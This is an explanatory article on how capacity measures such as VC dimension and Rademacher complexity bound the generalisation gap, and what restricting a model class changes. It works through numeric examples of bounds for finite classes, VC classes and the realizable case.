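# How VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and other capacity measures predict the effect of restricting a model class

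## What is a generalisation gap, and what does restricting a model class change?

In machine learning, the generalisation gap of a model is its average error on new data minus its average error on its training examples. The gap is usually positive, because a learning algorithm picks the model that best fits the training examples, and part of that fit is due to chance. Statistical learning theory relates the gap to the richness of the set of models from which the algorithm picks. Capacity measures quantify that richness. The two best known are the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, and Rademacher complexity. Upper bounds on the gap grow with either one. For the VC dimension, the bound is of order sqrt(C/N), where C is the capacity and N is the number of training examples. Rademacher complexity already depends on N and enters its bound without a square root.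 Restricting the set of models therefore seems likely to reduce the gap, but it may also exclude the good models, so a smaller gap does not always mean a lower error on new data.

### Risk, empirical risk and the class

*Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) describes the standard set-up. Each example pairs an input x with a label y. An unknown probability distribution P generates each example independently of the others, and P stays the same between training and use. The theory assumes nothing else about P. Labels may be noisy. For example, if 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, anyone who guesses sex from that height will be wrong at least 40% of the time. The independence assumption is strong, and it fails in some applications. In drug discovery, for instance, chemists choose which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample.

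A loss function measures the error of each prediction. For classification the usual choice is the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one), and for numerical predictions it is the squared error. The risk of a function h, written R(h), is its expected loss on a fresh example from P. The empirical risk, R_emp(h), is its average loss on the N training examples. A learning algorithm can compute only the empirical risk. The hypothesis class H is the set of functions the algorithm chooses from, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the function in H with the lowest empirical risk.

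Suppose a physicist measures the force needed to drag an object over a rough surface, at ten different weights, and the ten points lie close to a straight line. If H contains only straight lines, ERM with squared loss gives the ordinary least-squares line, which misses most points by a little. If H contains all polynomials up to degree nine, there are ten coefficients for ten points, so ERM finds a curve through every point and the empirical risk is zero. Between the points, that curve may swing widely to fit the measurement noise, and a repeat of the experiment could produce a very different curve. Most physicists would choose the line, but von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that the training data alone do not show which choice has the lower risk, because that depends on whether the true relation is the line or the complicated curve.

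### Three quantities that people confuse

Let f be the function that ERM picks and g the function in H with the lowest risk. The generalisation gap is R(f) − R_emp(f). The estimation error is R(f) − R(g), the extra risk from picking f instead of g. The test error is the average loss of f on held-out examples, and it estimates R(f).

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the test error of f because f is fixed before the held-out examples arrive. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n held-out examples, the probability that the average loss differs from the expected loss by e or more is at most 2·exp(−2ne²). With 10,000 examples and e = 0.02, that is less than one in a thousand. The inequality does not apply to the training error of f, because f was chosen using the training examples.

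Classifiers with the same risk can have very different gaps, and a classifier with a larger gap can have a lower risk. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf take inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label −1 below one half and +1 from there up. A classifier that stores the training labels and answers +1 everywhere else has a training error of 0 and a risk of 1/2, so its gap is 1/2. A classifier that always answers +1 also has a risk of 1/2, but its training error is roughly 1/2 too, so its gap is close to zero. It "generalises well" in the technical sense, although it predicts no better than random guessing. In their nearest-neighbour example, the correct label is +1 everywhere but noise flips 10% of the labels. A classifier that copies the label of the closest training point has a training error of 0 and a risk of about 0.18. Its gap is therefore also about 0.18, far larger than that of the constant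 classifier in the first example, although it predicts much better.

Estimation error also differs from the generalisation gap. If fair coin tosses decide the labels, every function has a risk of 1/2, so the estimation error is zero. Yet ERM over a rich class can fit all the training labels, which gives a gap of 1/2.

### Uniform convergence

What connects these quantities is uniform convergence: the empirical risk lies within some small e of the risk for every function in H at once. If that holds on a given training set, two lines give the rest:

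R(f) − R_emp(f) ≤ e

R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + e ≤ R_emp(g) + e ≤ R(g) + 2e

The first line applies the assumption to f, which is allowed because the assumption covers all of H. The second line appears in lecture slides by Tang (2025), *Machine Learning*. Its outer steps apply the assumption to f and to g, and its middle step holds because f has the lowest empirical risk in H. So the gap is at most e, and the estimation error of ERM is at most 2e.

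We can also show, without uniform convergence, that the average estimation error of ERM is at most its average gap. The function g does not depend on the sample, so its empirical risk equals R(g) on average over training sets, and under ERM the empirical risk of f is never higher than that of g. In the coin-toss case, the estimation error is much smaller than the gap.

Uniform convergence is a strong requirement, as Tang remarks, because it covers functions that ERM would never pick. Vapnik and Chervonenkis nevertheless proved that uniform convergence over the class is both necessary and sufficient for the risk of ERM to approach the lowest risk in the class as N grows. Their theorem concerns the limit, and a bound that is adequate there can still be far too pessimistic at the sample sizes available in practice.

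### Two ways to split the error

No function has a lower risk than the Bayes predictor, b, which gives the best possible answer at every input. For 0-1 loss that is the more probable label. The risk of f then splits into three parts:

R(f) = R(b) + (R(g) − R(b)) + (R(f) − R(g))

The first part is irreducible because it comes from noise in the labels, which no choice of class or algorithm can remove. The second is the approximation error, which depends on H and P but not on the sample. The third is the estimation error. For the physicist, straight lines have a large approximation error if friction follows a curve, while degree-nine polynomials have almost no approximation error but a larger estimation error. If the algorithm fails to find the minimum of the empirical risk, as often happens with neural networks, there is also a fourth part, the optimisation error.

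Statisticians use another split, the bias-variance decomposition. Imagine training the same algorithm on many independent training sets of size N and averaging the resulting predictions at each input. For squared loss,

expected risk = noise + bias + variance

where bias is the squared distance from the Bayes prediction to that average prediction, and variance is the squared distance from a single trained model's prediction to the average, both averaged over inputs (and variance over training sets too).

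The two splits are similar but not identical, so von Luxburg and Schölkopf are speaking loosely when they write that statisticians call the estimation error the variance and the approximation error the bias. Brown and Ali (2024) worked out the exact relation in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*. Approximation error compares the Bayes predictor with the best function in the class H, whereas bias compares it with the average trained model, which may lie outside H even though each trained model is in H. Their example is the regression stump, a function with a single step. Averaging a stump that steps at 1.6 with one that steps at 2.1 gives a function with two steps, which is not a stump. The average may therefore fit better than any function in H.

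In general, bias equals approximation error plus what Brown and Ali call estimation bias, which is the risk of the average model minus the risk of the best model in the class and can be negative. Variance equals the rest of the expected estimation error plus any optimisation error. When Brown and Ali grew regression trees of increasing depth on synthetic data, the bias fell to zero after depth six while the approximation error stayed above zero, so zero bias did not mean that the trees could represent the true function. The two decompositions coincide for ordinary least squares when the estimated coefficients are unbiased, for example when the true relation is linear, which may be why people often equate them.

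The approximation-estimation split holds for any loss, but the additive bias-variance formula holds only for squared loss and some related losses, and fails for 0-1 loss. Neither formula implies a trade-off, because both terms in a sum can fall together. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, found that bias and variance both fell as neural networks grew wider.

### What counts as a restriction

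Restricting a model class means replacing H with a strict subset H'. The most familiar way is to remove features or parameters, such as by capping the polynomial's degree at three instead of nine. A norm limit keeps all ten coefficients but bounds the sum of their squares, which rules out the most extreme swings. Sparsity allows only a few non-zero coefficients, say three, without fixing in advance which three. Weight sharing forces several parameters to take the same value. For example, a convolutional network, a common design for images, applies one small filter at every position in the picture, where an unrestricted network would have separate weights for each position. A symmetry requirement allows only functions that respect a given symmetry. If the output must be the same for x and −x, the polynomial can contain only even powers.

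Counting parameters is not enough to measure a restriction, because the norm limit shrinks the class while the count stays at ten. Removing parameters can also leave the class unchanged. Two linear layers in a row, with a wide enough middle, compute exactly the same functions as one linear layer, so merging them removes parameters but restricts nothing. The training procedure can narrow the choice of functions without changing H. Tang gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains most neural networks, which runs for a finite number of steps and can reach only part of a large class.

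Every function in H' is also in H, so restricting H to H' cannot reduce the lowest risk or the lowest training error. The approximation error therefore cannot fall. It stays the same if H' still contains a best function from H, as when the physicist's true relation is a line and the restriction removes only the higher powers.

Restricting H to a subset H' cannot raise its worst-case capacity. If H' can label a set of points in every possible way, so can H, so the VC dimension of H' is at most that of H. Rademacher complexity cannot rise either, because a maximum over fewer functions cannot be larger. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) lists this fact first among its structural results and calls it immediate from the definition. For the same reason, the largest distance between risk and empirical risk over the class cannot rise on any training set.

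All of this concerns the class as a whole, but ERM selects a single function, and it may select a different one from H' than from the full class. The generalisation gap or estimation error of the selected function can therefore increase even when the upper bound on it decreases.

### Why some restriction or preference is unavoidable

If H contains every function, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) can return a classifier that stores its training labels and gives arbitrary answers elsewhere. The no-free-lunch theorems, mostly due to David Wolpert in the 1990s, extend this problem from ERM to every learning algorithm.

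*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example using bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. A learner has seen six of the eight, so four labellings of the other two remain possible. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and none right under the last. Averaged over the four labellings, every learner therefore has an error of 1/2 on the unseen kinds, including one that always predicts the opposite of what the patterns in the data suggest.

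Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent", on average. This conclusion depends on weighting all labellings equally, which assumes that seen examples carry no information about unseen ones, and therefore that learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified that weighting. A more modest claim holds without it: for any algorithm that maps data to predictions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf quote a version in which, for every sample size and every classification rule, there is a distribution with no label noise on which the rule's expected risk is as close to 1/2 as one likes.

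This is consistent with the result that some rules approach the Bayes risk on every distribution as N goes to infinity. The k-nearest-neighbour rule, a majority vote among the k closest training points, does so if k grows with N but more slowly than N. But there is no guarantee of how quickly it approaches the Bayes risk, and at any finite N it performs poorly on some distribution.

So an algorithm needs an inductive bias, meaning a preference for some functions over others that does not come from the data. This bias can be a hard restriction to H' or a soft preference among the functions of a large class. How much the theorems matter in practice depends on the problems people meet. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it. That seems right, but it is an empirical claim that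 no theorem about learning could establish.

It also explains why the theory measures estimation error against the best function in H. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) compares the learned function with a benchmark class because, without assumptions about P, no algorithm is guaranteed to come close to the Bayes predictor. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accordingly describe ERM as a procedure with two inputs, the data and a class. Its guarantee is that the function it returns will be nearly as good as the best in the class the user supplies, even if that best function is poor.

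## Where does the sqrt(C/N) bound come from, and what does VC dimension count?

ERM returns a nearly best function whenever uniform convergence holds, so we still need to prove uniform convergence and find how it depends on the class. The easiest case is a class with finitely many functions.

### Finite classes

For a single function h, fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality applies as it did to the test error: R_emp(h) differs from R(h) by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nt²). (The letter t replaces e as the tolerance, because e will stand for Euler's number, 2.718.) The union bound extends this to all of H at once: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds up the |H| bad events and gets a probability of at most 2|H|·exp(−2Nt²) that any function in H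 is off by more than t. Now set this equal to delta, the failure probability one is willing to accept, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − delta, every h in H satisfies

|R(h) − R_emp(h)| ≤ sqrt((ln|H| + ln(2/delta)) / (2N))

The capacity C here is ln|H|. The logarithm appears because the probability in Hoeffding's inequality falls so quickly as t grows that a slightly larger t is enough to cover many more functions. Zhao interprets C as a description length, since naming one member of H takes log2|H| bits. A function that needs far fewer than N bits is unlikely to match N random labels.

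With N = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, the bound is 0.030 for a class of 2^20 functions (about a million) and 0.023 for a class of 2^10. Removing 99.9% of the functions therefore lowers the bound by less than a quarter. Even a single function has a bound of 0.014, because its error rate on 10,000 examples can differ from its true error rate by chance.

How loose the union bound is depends on how the functions relate to one another. Suppose fair coin tosses decide the labels and the 2^20 functions are unrelated, so that their training errors are independent. By a normal approximation, in one training set in twenty, some function's training error differs from 1/2 by more than 0.027, so the bound of 0.030 is nearly exact. Now suppose the functions are thresholds on a line, with cut-offs so close together that neighbours agree on almost every input. Their training errors rise and fall together, so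 the union bound counts almost the same event many times. Lampert (2018), in *Statistical Machine Learning*, calls the bound "usually overly pessimistic" for this reason.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A class with a real-valued parameter has infinitely many functions, so ln|H| is infinite and the bound is useless. But a classifier's training error depends only on how it labels the N training points, and with two labels there are at most 2^N ways to label them. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) therefore counts labellings instead of functions. Its growth function, G(n), is the largest number of labellings that H can produce on any set of n points. For rays on a line (+1 up to some cut-off, −1 beyond it), G(n) is only n + 1, although there are infinitely many rays.

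H shatters a set of n points if it can produce all 2^n labellings of that set. The VC dimension, d_VC, is the size of the largest set that H shatters, and it is infinite if H shatters arbitrarily large sets. A single shattered set of n points proves that d_VC is at least n, but proving that d_VC is less than n requires showing that H shatters no set of n points.

An interval classifier on the real line labels points +1 inside an interval and −1 outside it. An interval can cover both of two given points, either one alone, or neither, so the class shatters any two points. It cannot shatter three, because an interval that contains the two outer points also contains the middle one, so d_VC = 2. On n points, intervals produce n(n+1)/2 + 1 labellings, which for ten points is 56 of the 1,024 possible.

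A linear classifier with k features and an intercept computes a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant, and outputs the sign of the result. This class has d_VC = k + 1. It can shatter the set made up of the origin and the k points that have a 1 in one feature and 0 in the others. For any assignment of ±1 labels, the classifier gets every point right if the constant is half the origin's label and each weight is the label of the corresponding point, because a constant of size one half cannot change the sign of a weight of size one. No set of k + 2 points can be shattered, because any such set can be split into two groups whose convex hulls (the regions they span) overlap, and no flat boundary separates overlapping regions. In the plane, four points either form a quadrilateral, in which case no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, or one of them lies within the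 triangle or segment that the rest span, in which case no line separates it from them. Removing a feature lowers d_VC by one.

VC dimension can differ from the number of parameters. Both Zhao and Lampert give an example with one parameter, a. The classifier answers +1 where sin(ax) is positive and −1 elsewhere. If the points are at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, a can be chosen to produce any labelling. It is π times a sum that starts at 1 and adds 10 if the first point should be −1, 100 if the second should be, 1,000 if the third should be, and so on. For the labels −1, +1, −1 this gives a = 1011π. The angle ax is then 101.1π at the first point, 10.11π at the second and 1.011π at the third, and its sine is negative, positive and negative, as required. The same method works for any number of points, so d_VC is infinite.

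The class does not shatter every set, though. No value of a produces the labels +1, +1, −1, +1 on the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. VC dimension depends only on the sets of points that are easiest to shatter, which may look nothing like the data.

### The ghost sample

We cannot simply replace |H| with G(N) in the finite-class proof, because two functions that agree on all the training points can disagree elsewhere and so have different risks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem with a second sample of N examples, now usually called the ghost sample, which exists only in the proof. *The Fundamental Theorem of PAC Learning* (Shafer, 2021) gives a modern version of the argument.

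Suppose some function in H has a gap of more than t on the training set. The ghost sample is independent of the training set, so if N is at least 2/t², that function's average loss on the ghost sample is within t/2 of its risk with probability at least 1/2. When it is, the function's average losses on the two samples differ by at least t/2. Hence the probability that some function has a gap above t is at most twice the probability that some function's two averages differ by t/2 or more. The second event depends only on losses on the two samples, not on the risk, which can't be observed.

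Now only 2N examples matter, and on those H produces at most G(2N) labellings. Draw all 2N examples first, arrange them in N pairs, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. This has the same effect as drawing the two samples separately, but it fixes the list of labellings before the coin tosses, which the union bound requires. For one labelling, the difference between the two averages is itself an average of N independent terms, each between −1 and 1 with mean zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, it reaches t/2 in size with probability at most 2·exp(−Nt²/8). Adding this up over G(2N) labellings, and doubling because of the first step, gives a probability of at most 4·G(2N)·exp(−Nt²/8). Setting that equal to delta gives, for every function in H at once,

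|R(h) − R_emp(h)| ≤ sqrt((8/N) · ln(4·G(2N)/delta))

The bound is useful only if ln G(2N) grows more slowly than N. If H can produce every labelling, then ln G(2N) is 2N·ln 2, and the bound stays above 1 no matter how much data there is.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

The growth function turns out to have only two possible kinds of behaviour. Either G(n) = 2^n for every n, or it grows no faster than a power of n once n passes the VC dimension. The exact statement is the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah proved it independently in 1972, shortly after Vapnik and Chervonenkis had published a slightly weaker version:

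G(n) ≤ (n choose 0) + (n choose 1) + … + (n choose d_VC) ≤ (en/d_VC)^d_VC for n > d_VC

Shafer derives the lemma from a neater fact. On any finite set A, the number of labellings that H produces is at most the number of subsets of A that H shatters, counting the empty set. The proof is by induction, removing one point, a, from A. Each labelling that H produces on the remaining points extends to a in either one way or two, so the number of labellings of A is the number of labellings of the remaining points plus the number of those that extend both ways. By induction, the number of labellings of the remaining points is at most the number of shattered subsets without a. The number that extend both ways is at most the number of shattered subsets that contain a, because if these labellings shatter a set B, then H shatters B together with a. Adding the two bounds gives the total number of shattered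 subsets of A. No shattered subset has more than d_VC points, so this total is at most the sum in the lemma, which counts all subsets of that size or smaller.

For intervals the first inequality is an equality. For a class with d_VC = 10 and 20,000 points, the lemma allows about 10^37 labellings out of roughly 10^6020. Putting the lemma into the ghost-sample bound gives

gap ≤ sqrt((8/N) · (d_VC · ln(2eN/d_VC) + ln(4/delta)))

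With N = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, the bound is 0.71 for d_VC = 100 and 0.27 for d_VC = 10. Cutting the VC dimension by a factor of ten reduces the bound by a factor of about 2.6. The square root alone would give 3.2, but the logarithm grows as d_VC shrinks.

A bound of 0.71 is of little use, since it allows a classifier with no training errors to be wrong on 71% of new examples. Some of this looseness comes from the proof, and Lampert states a version with smaller constants that gives 0.35 and 0.14 for the same two cases. Lampert adds that such bounds are non-trivial only when N exceeds d_VC. With the constants from the ghost-sample proof, N must be far larger than d_VC. For d_VC = 100, the bound falls below 1 only at about 4,400 examples.

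The VC bound can also be much looser than the finite-class bound when both apply. Suppose a computer stores the sine classifier's parameter as a 32-bit number. The class then has at most 2^32 functions. Shattering n points takes 2^n functions, so the VC dimension is at most 32 instead of infinite. At N = 10,000, the VC bound for d_VC = 32 is 0.44, while the finite-class bound is 0.036. Rounding a parameter, a seemingly minor restriction, can therefore give a fairly tight guarantee to a class that had none.

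### Lower bounds and the logarithm

No proof or algorithm can improve on sqrt(d_VC/N) by more than a constant factor if the guarantee has to hold for every distribution. Shafer states that, up to constants, (d_VC + ln(1/delta))/t² examples are enough to bring the largest gap in H below t with probability 1 − delta and, for some distribution, necessary. The same holds for the estimation error, where the lower bound applies to every algorithm, not just ERM.

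The lower bound comes from a coin-tossing argument. Suppose the data are spread evenly over d_VC points that H shatters, and the label at each point is the toss of a coin with a small bias of about t in an unknown direction. To match the best function in H, the learner has to find the direction at every point. That takes about 1/t² tosses per point, but each point appears only about N/d_VC times in the sample. If N is well below d_VC/t², the learner guesses wrong at a sizeable share of the points, and its excess risk is of order t.

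If d_VC is infinite, no amount of data is enough to guarantee learning H on every distribution. Zhao's reason is the oatmeal argument on a larger scale. For any N, H shatters some set of many more than N points, and the labels on the points seen carry no information about the labels on the rest. Some algorithm can therefore learn H on every distribution exactly when d_VC is finite.

The ghost-sample proof loses a factor of ln(N/d_VC) compared with the lower bound. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, credit chaining with removing this factor and trace the technique to a 1994 paper by Michel Talagrand. The union bound in the ghost-sample proof treats two labellings that differ on three points as unrelated. Chaining starts from a coarse list of representative labellings and reaches every other one through successively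 finer corrections. There are many fine corrections, but each changes the average loss very little, so they add little to the bound. For ERM, this gives a bound of order sqrt((d_VC + ln(1/delta))/N), which no algorithm can improve by more than a constant factor. Shafer remarks that the logarithm would usually make little difference in practice.

### When some function in the class makes no errors

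The picture changes if H contains a function with a risk of zero, which learning theorists call the realizable case. ERM then returns a function with no training errors, and the only way it can fail is for a bad function to get through the sample without a mistake. A function with a risk above t does so with probability at most (1 − t)^N, which is no more than exp(−tN). The exponent contains t where Hoeffding's inequality has t², and for small t that makes a large difference. For a finite class, the union bound now gives

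R(f) ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/delta)) / N

There is no square root. With 2^20 functions and N = 10,000 the bound is 0.0017, compared with 0.030 before.

For infinite classes, a ghost-sample argument gives a rate of order d_VC·ln(N/d_VC)/N. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) quotes a form with explicit constants, in which the probability that some function in H makes no errors on N examples yet has risk above t is at most 2·(13/t)^(2·d_VC)·exp(−tN/4). Solving this for t gives the last two figures in the right-hand column below.

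| Class (N = 10,000, delta = 0.05) | Bound on the gap, any distribution | Bound on the risk, if some function in H has zero risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2^20 functions | 0.030 | 0.0017 |
| 2^10 functions | 0.023 | 0.0010 |
| d_VC = 100 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| d_VC = 10 | 0.27 | 0.047 |

Restricting H lowers the bound in the right-hand column more than the one in the left. Reducing d_VC from 100 to 10 lowers the right-hand bound by a factor of more than six, compared with 2.6 for the left. But the right-hand bound holds only if the smaller class still contains a function with no errors, which becomes less likely the more one restricts H.

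Noise-free labels do not guarantee the faster rate. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner that, for every d, some class of VC dimension d still needs about d/t² examples when each input has one fixed label. The class needs that many because none of its functions matches those labels. Rates between 1/sqrt(N) and 1/N are possible when the noise is limited in certain ways.

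In the realizable case, the upper and lower bounds have the same rate, apart from a logarithm, but their values can be far apart. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) states that any algorithm needs at least (d_VC − 1)/(32t) examples on some distribution, for t up to 1/8 and delta up to 1/100. With N = 10,000 and d_VC = 100, this rules out an error guarantee below 0.0003, while the upper bound in the table is 0.30, about a thousand times larger.

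### Learners that beat ERM

The logarithm is a real weakness of ERM in the realizable case, though not in the general one. Ben-David and colleagues note that for some classes no proper learner, meaning one whose output always belongs to H, can avoid it. Whether an improper learner could avoid it remained open for decades. Hans Simon nearly removed the logarithm in 2015 with a majority vote among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data, and Hanneke then removed it completely, also with a majority vote.

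The idea is that classifiers trained on different data rarely make the same mistake. Suppose the first classifier has risk r, and a second classifier fits M fresh examples without error. About rM of those examples fall in the region where the first classifier is wrong, and because the second fits them all, its error rate within that region is of order d_VC·ln(rM/d_VC)/(rM). Multiplying by r gives the probability that both are wrong, which is of order d_VC·ln(rM/d_VC)/M. If r is close to d_VC/M, the logarithm is only a constant. Hanneke builds the training subsets recursively, with large overlaps, so that the argument can start from votes whose risk is already that low.

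Hanneke's method requires a lot of computation. It trains N^0.79 classifiers, according to *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026), or about 1,500 for N = 10,000, and each uses at least half of the data. Larsen proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022) that bagging has the same optimal rate and needs only a logarithmic number of classifiers. Bagging is a common method from the 1990s that trains each classifier on a random resample of the training set and takes a vote. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy showed that three classifiers are enough, each trained on a separate third of the data. Their vote is wrong only where at least two of the three are wrong.

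These results concern rates. The constant in Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's theorem is ten million, so for d_VC = 10 and delta = 0.05 it guarantees nothing until there are about 130 million examples. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) points out that Hanneke's learner is improper, meaning that it can return a classifier outside H. For example, a vote among three linear classifiers can have a bent boundary and so lie outside H, much as the average of two stumps does. The best guarantee for a class can therefore come from an algorithm that sometimes returns a classifier outside that class.

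### What "worst case over distributions" means

The VC bound holds for every distribution P. Lampert notes the drawback that P does not appear in the bound, so its value is the same for easy and hard problems. For example, the bound can be 0.71 when the true gap is 0.01.

The lower bounds show only that some distribution is hard for the class. The distribution in the proof puts all its weight on a shattered set, and its labels follow no pattern. It also changes with N, because the bias of the coins that generate the labels has to shrink as the sample grows. On a fixed distribution, the estimation error can fall much faster. For instance, if H is finite and has a single best function, the probability that ERM picks any other function eventually falls exponentially with N.

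The bound can be much smaller when P is taken into account. Linear classifiers with 100 features and an intercept have d_VC = 101, which gives a bound of 0.72 at N = 10,000. Suppose the features are so strongly related that every input lies on one straight line in the 100-dimensional space. Each classifier is then a threshold on that line, and the 20,000 points in the proof have at most 40,000 labellings. Replacing G(2N) with 40,000 gives a bound of 0.11. The class and its VC dimension are unchanged, but most of the class's flexibility is in directions in which the inputs do not vary.

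The second half of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 paper gives a condition that does depend on P. It uses the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings that H produces on a random sample of N points, averaged over samples and divided by N. Uniform convergence holds on P if and only if this quantity tends to zero as N grows. Even a class of infinite VC dimension can satisfy this condition. For example, if the only inputs that occur are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, the sine classifiers produce at most 1,024 labellings on a sample of any size, so uniform convergence holds.

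## What does Rademacher complexity measure, and when is it tighter?

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's condition on P counts the labellings of a random sample, regardless of how many points they differ on. Rademacher complexity also depends on P, but it measures how closely the functions in a class can match random noise on the sample. It applies to real-valued functions as well as classifiers, so it can show the effect of limiting the size of a model's weights.

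### Matching random signs

Take a sample S of N points and toss a fair coin for each point, which gives signs s_1, …, s_N, each +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F on S is

Rad_S(F) = average over coin tosses of [ max over f in F of (1/N)·(s_1·f(x_1) + … + s_N·f(x_N)) ]

The expected Rademacher complexity, Rad(F), is the average of Rad_S(F) over samples of size N from P. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer define both Rad_S(F) and Rad(F) this way in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) also doubled the sum and took its absolute value, so their figures are about twice as large. According to *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* (2016), researchers later realised that most new applications did not need the absolute value.

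A class with a single function has a complexity of 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class of ±1 classifiers that shatters the sample has a complexity of 1, because whatever the signs are, some classifier in the class matches them all.

Rays on a line (+1 up to some cut-off, −1 beyond it) lie between these extremes. On two distinct points, rays produce the labellings (+,+), (+,−) and (−,−). If the coins give one of these patterns, some ray matches both signs and the maximum is 1. If they give (−,+), every ray misses at least one sign, so the maximum is 0. The four patterns are equally likely, so the complexity is (3·1 + 1·0)/4 = 3/4. On three distinct points, rays match four of the eight patterns exactly. On the other four, they match at most two of the three signs, so the maximum is 1/3 and the complexity is (4·1 + 4·1/3)/8 = 2/3.

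If the two points coincide, rays can produce only (+,+) and (−,−), and the complexity falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The VC dimension of rays is 1 in both cases. If P puts half its weight on each of two locations, a sample of two points covers both half the time, so the expected complexity is the average of 3/4 and 1/2, which is 5/8.

For larger samples, we can treat the running sum of the signs, from left to right, as a random walk. A ray that labels the first k points +1 and the rest −1 scores twice the walk's height after k steps, minus the walk's final height. Over 10,000 steps, the final height averages zero and the highest point averages about 79. The complexity of rays on 10,000 distinct points is therefore about 2·79/10,000, or 0.016.

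Rademacher complexity has a simpler interpretation for ±1 classifiers. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* that it equals one minus twice the lowest training error that the class can reach, on average, on random labels. For example, the best ray gets about 49.2% of 10,000 random labels wrong. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) give a second interpretation, which applies to a class of losses. Random signs split the sample into a pretend training set (plus signs) and a pretend test set (minus signs), and the complexity measures how far apart the losses on the two sets can be.

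### From random signs to a bound on the gap

The second reading is close to a proof. Let L contain, for each h in H, the function that gives h's loss on an example (x, y). Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and let D be the largest value of R(h) − R_emp(h) over H. Bandeira and colleagues first show that D is usually close to its average, and then bound that average.

Replacing one training example changes every empirical risk, and therefore D, by at most 1/N. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any quantity with this property. It implies that D exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). So with probability at least 1 − delta, D is at most its average plus sqrt(ln(1/delta)/(2N)).

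To bound the average of D, bring back the ghost sample. The risk of h is its average loss on a ghost sample, averaged over all ghost samples. The maximum of an average is never more than the average of the maximum, so the average of D is at most the average of

max over h of (1/N)·[(loss on ghost example 1 − loss on training example 1) + … + (loss on ghost example N − loss on training example N)]

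Swapping a ghost example with its training partner changes the sign of one difference and does not affect the probabilities. We can therefore put a random sign in front of each difference. This step is called symmetrisation. Maximising over the ghost terms and the training terms separately can only increase the total, and each part then equals Rad(L). With probability at least 1 − delta, every h in H satisfies

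R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + 2·Rad(L) + sqrt(ln(1/delta)/(2N))

The VC proof used the same ghost sample and coin flips, but then applied a union bound over labellings. The Rademacher bound keeps the average maximum instead, so functions that make nearly the same errors add almost nothing to the bound.

The bound also holds with Rad_S(L), which is computed from the training sample, in place of Rad(L), if the last term becomes 3·sqrt(ln(2/delta)/(2N)). This term is larger because Rad_S(L) can differ from its average, Rad(L), and bounding that difference takes a second use of McDiarmid's inequality. For N = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, the last term grows from 0.012 to 0.041.

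Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, also give a lower bound, using the definition of Rademacher complexity with absolute values. On average, the largest distance between risk and empirical risk in the class is at most 2·Rad(L) and at least Rad(L)/2 − sqrt(ln 2/(2N)). Apart from that last term, Rademacher complexity therefore determines this average to within a factor of four, and it tends to zero exactly when uniform convergence holds on P. The VC dimension has no such property on a given P.

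### From the loss class to the model class

The bound uses the complexity of the losses, Rad(L), but a restriction usually applies to the models, whose complexity is Rad(H). For ±1 classifiers with 0-1 loss, the loss is (1 − y·h(x))/2. The constant term averages to zero over the random signs, and a random sign times a fixed label is still a random sign. So Rad(L) is exactly half of Rad(H), and the bound on the gap becomes Rad(H) + sqrt(ln(1/delta)/(2N)).

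For rays on a continuous distribution, with N = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, the Rademacher bound gives 0.016 + 0.012 = 0.028. The ghost-sample bound gives 0.11 for the same class, even with the exact growth function.

For real-valued functions, the link is the contraction lemma. If a function φ is Lipschitz with constant c, meaning its output never changes by more than c times the change in its input, then applying φ to every function in F multiplies the complexity by at most c. To see why, suppose we fix every sign except the last and average over that one. The result contains φ(f(x_N)) − φ(g(x_N)), where f is the best function when the last sign is plus and g is the best when it is minus. This difference is at most c·|f(x_N) − g(x_N)|, and we can drop the absolute value because swapping f and g leaves the other terms unchanged. This replaces φ with a factor of c at one point, and the same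 argument works at the others.

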